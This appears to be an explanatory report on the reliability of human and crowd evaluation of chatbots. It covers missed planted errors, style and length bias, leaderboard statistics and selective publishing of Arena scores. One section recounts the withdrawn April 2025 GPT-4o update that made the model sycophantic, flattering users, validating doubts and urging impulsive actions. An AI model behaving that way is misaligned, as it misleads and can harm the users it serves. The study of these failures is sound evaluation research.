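
The crowdworkers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. They found few errors even though the question was specific and the instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They probably didn't have time, since the pay rates imply that they typically spent less than three minutes checking both responses in a pair for seven kinds of error.

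The researchers used their own judgements as the standard, and they accept that these weren't strictly unbiased, since they knew what the experiment was testing. They also checked only about 60 responses per instruction, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% is a difference of about two responses.

The method of combining marks also makes individual workers look worse than they were. Hosking and colleagues took the majority view of four workers and counted an even split as half an error. If each worker independently spotted 30% of the errors, this rule would record only about 22% of them. Most workers would still be missing most errors, but the table overstates how many.

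A third group of workers rated how assertive the responses were, and their ratings correlated with the quality scores at 0.68. This doesn't show that confidence raised the scores, because a good response may also seem more assertive. The hidden instructions don't isolate the effect of confidence either, because they changed the content as well as the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model instructed to be cautious wrote that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. That reply deserves a lower score than a recipe for sloe gin, regardless of tone.

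### Planting errors in answers

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, the language mistakes and the factual errors. They then corrected the versions by hand where necessary. In one answer about stress, the major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day and to practise "Floga", a mix of flute-playing and yoga.

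The researchers collected pairwise comparisons from 377 crowdworkers. They also had 20 experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judge a sample of 200 pairs. The table shows some of the resulting ratings on the Elo scale.

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
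| About three major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating from crowdworkers by 121 points, while three major errors lowered a long answer's rating by only 66. Crowdworkers therefore rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one, by a margin that corresponds to winning 58% of comparisons. Experts rated the short correct answer higher, but their ratings are imprecise because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

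Nobody needs specialist knowledge to doubt the advice about coffee, so many crowdworkers probably didn't read closely. Others may have noticed the errors and still given credit for the extra detail, as GPT-4 sometimes did when it judged the same answers. The crowdworkers' evaluations did not improve significantly when Wu and Aji had people judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) kept style as constant as they could by having one model write two answers to each of 100 factual prompts. They then changed one to three facts, such as a name, number or date, in one answer of each pair. Three non-expert raters judged every pair. The raters called 18% of the comparisons a tie and picked the answer without planted errors in 76.8% of the rest.

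We can use these figures to estimate how often the raters noticed an error. With ties included in the total, they picked the better answer about 63% of the time and the worse one about 19%. If raters who noticed nothing either called a tie or guessed, and their guesses were equally likely to be right or wrong, then about 19% of the choices were correct guesses. That leaves about 44% in which the rater noticed an error.

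That is far better than the crowdworkers did in the study by Hosking and colleagues, but still less than half. A GPT-4o judge with a web-based fact-checking tool did somewhat better than the people, at 81%. Real comparisons may be harder for people than these, because differences in length and tone can distract them from the facts.

### What voters reward

Other studies measure how style affects preferences without inserting errors. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether people prefer text with more of the words that language models overuse, probably because training on human feedback encouraged them. Participants preferred the versions with more of these words by a small margin, 52.4% to 47.6%. When the text contained "nuanced", they chose those versions only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because the word stood out.

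Citations show more clearly whether voters check what they read, because a citation can look convincing without supporting the claim beside it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots, nearly all of which could search the web. They used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim in a sample of about 800 conversations, then added the counts of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to a Bradley–Terry model.

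The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters seemed to reward both about equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Voters might prefer an answer with many irrelevant citations because it is also more thorough.

Voters also preferred longer answers, but less strongly when they wanted to look up a fact. The coefficient for length was 0.156 for those requests and 0.334 overall. This suggests that how much voters reward length depends partly on what they want from an answer.

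Arena's statistical adjustment for length and formatting removes some of the advantage that models gain from style. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, reports that on difficult prompts the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place and Llama-3.1-405B up to third. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone.

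However, the adjustment can't correct for faults that voters miss. Suppose two answers have the same length, formatting and tone, but one contains a false date. The style terms are then zero, and voters who overlook the date will split evenly between the answers.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Raters like some faults. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

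Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. OpenAI's own test sets generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. A/B tests give different versions to different users and compare them using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It chose to rely on the positive user signals over the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

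The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes to training had combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI says that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects. In a passage quoted by the software blogger Willison (2025), the company admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

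OpenAI published no figures from the A/B tests, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update. The case also doesn't show that users failed to notice the flattery, since they may have noticed and enjoyed it. A rater who sees a single exchange can't observe a pattern of flattery. One warm reply can be appropriate, and the problem may become obvious only after the chatbot has praised several bad ideas.

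A specific test for sycophancy might well have caught the problem, and OpenAI said it would add one. But the only warning came from experts' general impressions. A checklist covers only the faults someone thought to include, so the case also supports giving experienced testers time to use a chatbot freely and taking their doubts seriously.

### When raters do notice

People reliably notice gross faults. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, workers scored pairs of responses in which one answered the wrong request, and they gave that one the lower score more than 97% of the time. Professionals can also find many faults in fluent text. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites research in which 45% of AI-generated responses had at least one significant problem, and reports that journalists found misquoted and invented sources.

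Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, tested raters who had expertise and time. Ten scientists and engineers each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. In two-hour sessions, they judged answers from Mixtral, an older open-weight model. They first commented freely, then worked through a list of questions about specific errors.

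All ten experts noticed misinterpretations of their papers without prompting, and eight noticed wrong details. One answer said a diffractive optic works through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The expert objected that it works by diffraction, not by any of these. Most other readers would probably have missed the mistake.

Invented citation details were much harder to spot. Without prompting, only one expert noticed any, after seeing a mistake in their own name. With the list, eight did, according to the paper's summary table, although the text names only five. The experts always used the list second, so some of the improvement may come from looking at the answers again. Still, even experts judging answers about their own work seem to need a reminder to check such details.

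Asking raters a specific question helps less when they lack the knowledge to answer it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 300 members of the public. Participants rated doctors' answers and AI answers that physicians considered low in accuracy as about equally valid and trustworthy.

Writing quality may explain part of this result, because some of the doctors' answers were clumsy and had typing errors. The low-accuracy group could also include answers that most physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate. But one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. Most people couldn't judge the answer without looking it up, however precisely a researcher worded the rating question.

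Asking people to look for errors can also produce false alarms. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a check of 108 error marks made by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. Only 45.3% of the marks were fully correct, though some of the others may have been partly right or in the wrong category.

The case for specific checks is therefore strongest when raters have the time and knowledge to carry them out. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues were asked a clear yes-or-no question about factual errors and still missed most of them. Many conversational faults are easier to check, so a specific question would probably help more with them than with medical facts. For example, a rater only has to reread the user's message to see that it never mentioned an interview.

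### An experiment that would settle the question

The planted-error test by Findeis and colleagues comes closest to settling the question, but it covered only factual answers, one method of judging and three raters. A fuller experiment would start with good replies to open-ended messages and make a faulty copy of each. Some copies would contain a false fact, and others would contradict an earlier message, praise a bad plan or assume something about the user. In the job-rejection example, one version might offer to go through the user's application and the other the interview. Independent readers would confirm that the two versions were equally fluent and that the fault was real.

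The researchers would randomly assign raters to score single replies, compare pairs or mark specific behaviours, with the same paid time per reply. Each method would have both crowdworkers and experts, and could also include model judges. For each method, the researchers would calculate how often the sound version came out ahead, counting a tie as half. A result of 50% would mean the method couldn't distinguish the versions. The raters in the study by Findeis and colleagues would score about 72% on this measure. Reliably distinguishing that from 80% would take about 440 pairs per method.

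Another group of raters would see the same replies with the fault pointed out. If their verdicts differed substantially from those of the raters who weren't told, the latter had probably missed the fault. If the verdicts were similar, either the raters who weren't told had noticed the fault or raters didn't think it mattered, and their reasons could help show which. The researchers would also count how often raters marked faults in the sound versions, because raters who flagged everything would catch every planted fault.

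If raters identified the sound version much more often by marking behaviours than by scoring or comparing, the case for specific checks would be strong. If all three methods worked about equally well, researchers could use the cheapest one and add behaviour labels only when they needed to know what was wrong. If experts did well with every method while crowdworkers did badly with all three, researchers would gain more from finding better raters than from changing the questions.

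## Whether disagreement cancels out when many votes are pooled

Individual raters miss faults and disagree with one another. Pooling thousands of votes can cancel out these errors, as defenders of large leaderboards hope, but only if voters make different mistakes.

### What more votes can and can't remove

When researchers use n independent votes to estimate how often one chatbot beats another, the expected squared error of the estimate is

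mean squared error = bias² + variance ÷ n

Pooling more votes reduces the error caused by random variation among individual votes (variance), but not the error that voters share (bias).

Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but one wins 53% of votes because voters prefer its longer replies. The bias is then 3 percentage points.

| Votes | Typical error from chance | Error from bias | Typical total error |
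|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 5.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |

After 10,000 votes, almost all of the remaining error is bias. The wordier chatbot's lead is six times its standard error, so the lead looks certain.

The 53% correctly shows which chatbot these voters prefer, but it is misleading as a guide to which chatbot is more accurate or which one other people would prefer. A bias that affects both chatbots equally does little harm to the comparison between them. This may be why Arena voters' choices between models held steady in 2024 even as voters rejected both replies more often.

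Voters can also share errors about particular replies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with ten model judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges compared 1,133 pairs of replies for which trusted labels gave the better one, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

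n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

which is about 3.5 for these ten. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.206, or about 4.9. Stronger judges weren't more independent. On a subset of 400 pairs, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 92% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the original ten, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

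Errors about particular replies can still cancel out across many conversations. If every judge misreads a joke in one conversation, that may help one chatbot, and a different misreading may help its rival in the next. Because judges can share an error about the same pair of replies, researchers should count each pair as one observation, however many judges see it. When Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs from one category of prompts, 28% of the samples showed a significant difference only when every vote was wrongly counted as independent. Adding more conversations won't cancel out a shared error that keeps favouring the same chatbot.

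### Experts and crowdworkers

Researchers can look for such errors by having two groups judge the same replies. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons among six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. In 2,885 cases, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups named opposite winners in 9.2% of these cases and differed in 23.6%, counting cases where only one group called a tie. Yet Jha got the same ranking of the six models from either group's votes.

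Jha found the same pattern in MT-Bench when comparing the judgments of the benchmark's creators with those of the experts they had recruited. The two groups picked opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 cases, but again ranked six models in the same order.

The 9.2% disagreement between experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref could arise by chance even if the two groups have the same tastes. If every rater had an 82% chance of picking the more popular reply, two experts who agreed with each other and two crowdworkers who agreed with each other would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. Comparing two crowdworkers with two others would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance, but MultiPref has only two crowdworkers for each pair of replies.

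The win rates are better evidence of a difference between the groups. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Judging by how many labels changed, chance alone would produce shifts of roughly 1 point. So the groups probably favoured somewhat different models, although six models are too few to be sure.

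Jha then estimated how often such shifts would reorder a larger ranking. Two neighbouring models swap places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. That difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The estimate assumes that the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the models are evenly spaced over the same 20-point range as the original six.

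| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one pair swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

To check the first row, Jha repeatedly resampled the real comparisons and found that the two groups' rankings differed in 28% of the samples, matching the figure in that row. The match looks like a coincidence, though Jha treats it as a reason to trust the other rows. The six real models weren't evenly spaced, and two of them were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that those two had a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance of at least one swap among the six can't be as low as 28%. With the real gaps, the same calculation gives about 60%. Resampling gives a lower figure because it starts from the shifts that occurred, and those happened not to change the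 order.

Jha's main conclusion still seems right, because leaderboards with dozens of models include many with similar win rates. But a swap between two models whose win rates differ by one point hardly matters, and models more than about 4.3 points apart have less than a 5% chance of swapping places. The calculation also assumes that shifts in larger rankings would be just as big, but more votes would reduce the part of those shifts that comes from chance.

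For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, who talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns and then chose a winner. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's model Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

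Some disagreement between age groups did not affect the result, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall. Participants also chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have asked for different things rather than judged the same replies differently. Many of the lower-ranked models had such close ratings that a small change could move them several places.

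If groups do want different things, a single ranking may have nothing near the top that suits some of them. To prevent this, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, propose that no more than roughly 1/k of users should prefer some model outside the top k to every model in it. They show with Arena data that Bradley–Terry rankings can break this rule, because such rankings give each model a single rating for everyone.

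Adding model judges to the pool wouldn't necessarily balance it. Jha had three open-weight models, two Qwen and one Google Gemma, judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons with the responses shown in both orders. When a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points for the three models. Including the inconsistent verdicts shrank the gaps to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, two of which could be due to chance. Jha suggests that the models may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from ratings used in training, but couldn't test this. If that is the cause, adding such judges to a crowd-voted leaderboard would add votes with the same bias.

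### How two votes changed first place

Even without shared errors, a few votes can decide the order of two nearly tied models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding those votes. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' ratings, removes the votes that contribute most, and recalculates all the ratings. The recalculation is exact, so any reported change of order is real, but the search may miss other small sets of votes that would also change the order.

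In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, the 1106 model had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such an upset can lower a model's rating almost twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent, because the Bradley–Terry model gave the loser a high probability of winning. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. MT-Bench was less sensitive to removed votes, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355.

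This differs from ordinary sampling error, which is how much the ratings would vary if another random set of people had voted. Huang and colleagues picked the votes whose removal would affect the results most, whereas removing two votes at random would almost never matter.

Even a statistically significant lead can depend on a small share of the votes. If A beats B by 5,100 votes to 4,900, the lead is just significant at the 5% level, but removing 201 of A's wins, or 2% of all votes, would put B ahead. With a million votes, a lead of 500,980 to 499,020 is about equally significant, but removing only 0.2% of the votes could reverse it. In a large dataset, it is therefore less alarming than it sounds that removing a small percentage of votes could reverse a lead.

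Two votes are so few that the two GPT-4 models were effectively tied. Confidence intervals would normally reveal such a tie, and Arena now uses them to report a "rank spread", the best and worst position each model could plausibly hold. In other cases, a model was alone in first place by its confidence interval but lost that status when Huang and colleagues removed a few votes, as one would expect when a lead is only just significant.

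Removing the most influential votes is more useful than a confidence interval for checking how vulnerable a ranking is to careless or dishonest voters, because their votes needn't be random. Neither method detects a bias that most voters share.

### Related models and Luce's axiom

The Bradley–Terry model can introduce an error that more votes don't remove. It relies on Luce's axiom, the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. On a leaderboard, this means that odds multiply, so if A beats B by two to one and B beats C by three to one, A should beat C by six to one.

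*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses an example that the economist Gerard Debreu published in 1960 to explain why disagreement may not cancel out when the models are closely related. Two recordings of the same piece differ in only a few details, so most listeners may agree on which is better. But their choice between either recording and a different piece depends on taste. The better recording can therefore easily beat the other, yet do only slightly better than it against a different piece.

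To test this, Bakshi and colleagues used 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They added a multiplier, k, to the usual formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (A's score − B's score)

The multiplier k, set to 1 for unrelated models, was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%.

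Correcting for these relationships hardly changed the ranking, and no model moved by more than 8 rating points. The multiplier makes a lead bigger without changing which model is ahead, and the scores depend mostly on votes between unrelated models, which made up about 89% of the total. But in votes set aside for testing, the uncorrected scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even, in log-odds.

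That matters to a company checking whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many there were.

The size of the effect is uncertain, especially for versions of the same model, where the estimate uses only 17 pairs and falls from 1.37 to 1.19 if ties count as half a win, as they do on Arena. Votes from 2025 show an effect in the same direction but are too few to confirm its size. The researchers also couldn't separate two possible causes. Related models may be easier to compare because their replies are alike, or voters may disagree about a company's general style while agreeing on which of its models is better.

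### Publishing the best of several scores

Developers can also bias a leaderboard by privately testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested 10 private models there between January and March of that year. Several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

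Suppose all the versions are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 10 rating points. Some will score too high by chance, and the developer will publish the highest.

| Versions tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | about 6 points |
| 10 | about 15 points |
| 27 | about 20 points |

The researchers tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so the difference was sampling error. That is true, but a developer who can publish only the higher score still benefits from that error.

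Arena's stronger argument is that the inflation is small and temporary. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation behind the table gives about 14 points for the same numbers, so Arena's figure is plausible. One of the paper's simulations shows a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, but that result depends on how much the versions differ, and Arena objects that the researchers chose that spread arbitrarily. If some versions really are better, part of the gain reflects a better model, at least by the voters' standards.

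New votes dilute the inflation. If a score is 20 points too high when a developer publishes it, and the model then gets as many new votes as it already had, the combined score will be about 10 points too high. If it gets nine times as many new votes as it had at publication, the excess will be about 2 points.

Arena says every developer may test private versions. After the criticism, it planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model received another 2,000 votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Willison complained that Arena's first reply ignored the incentive for companies to submit dozens of versions and hide the weaker scores.

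Counting only votes cast after release would remove the inflation from lucky scores, but developers could still choose whichever version best suits Arena's voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every score and limiting how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Outsiders could then at least see how much selection had taken place.

Developers can also train models on Arena data. In the paper's experiment, raising the share of that data in the training mix from none to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model, with no human votes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the model would gain on Arena itself, but it suggests that developers can adapt models to a particular test.

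### What Arena measures besides votes

In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking, to measure factual accuracy that votes can miss. An automated system extracts claims that can be checked online, and search agents estimate how likely each one is to be true. The reply whose claims have the higher average likelihood wins the comparison on factuality, which counts for 25% of the combined ranking by default.

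Most of the models that voters like best lose points as the weight on factuality increases, and votes are only weakly correlated with factuality scores. This is good evidence that votes are a poor measure of accuracy, however many Arena collects. It doesn't show how often voters overlook false claims, because they may notice a mistake and still prefer the more useful answer. The fact-checking agents can also make mistakes, including ones they share.

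Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, covers tasks that models carry out with tools, such as writing software. Instead of collecting pairwise votes, Arena assigns models to sessions at random and measures five signals:

- whether users mark the task as a success
- whether they praise or complain about the work
- how well the model responds to corrections
- how well it handles failed commands
- whether it tries to use tools that don't exist

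Arena has already revised some of these scores. According to its changelog, the correction score originally gave no credit to models that got things right the first time, but since September it has. Users' praise may have the same biases as votes, but a call to a tool that doesn't exist is a failure whatever the user thinks of it. The separate Arena Alignment Index compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions.

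Arena also trained a model, called AutoEval, on millions of human votes to score new chatbots before enough people have judged them. For chatbots released after the training data ended, its ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from real votes. AutoEval is useful for predicting what voters will prefer, but it probably also reproduces their shared biases.

### Rankings that could settle the question

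To find out how much disagreement cancels out, researchers need a large ranking in which several identified people from different groups judge the same replies. Most public datasets don't allow this. Jha couldn't use PRISM because only one participant judged each conversation. Jha also couldn't use HelpSteer2 because its publishers had combined the scores and removed the raters' identities.

Some newer datasets come closer to having enough raters per reply to compare groups of people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one that includes 2,582 prompts, each judged by at least ten people. Two-thirds of all the dataset's comparisons are in languages other than English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) draws on over 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions, but it has three to five raters per sample, which is too few to compare several groups on the same reply.

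A better study would rank about 30 models, with at least four site visitors, four crowdworkers and four experts judging each comparison. Researchers would first split each group at random and rank the models separately using each half's votes. Differences between the halves would show how much rankings vary by chance. If rankings from different groups differed no more than that, most of the disagreement would be noise, and pooling votes would remove it. If they differed more, and the gap didn't close as votes accumulated, the groups would have different preferences or make different mistakes.

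Reliably detecting a two-point difference between groups in a model's win rate would take about 6,600 comparisons per model, assuming the groups' verdicts differ as much as they do in MultiPref. Since each comparison involves two models, 30 models would need about 100,000 comparisons, roughly ten times as many as MultiPref has.

The groups might also agree because they all make the same mistake, so some of the comparisons should include replies with planted faults.
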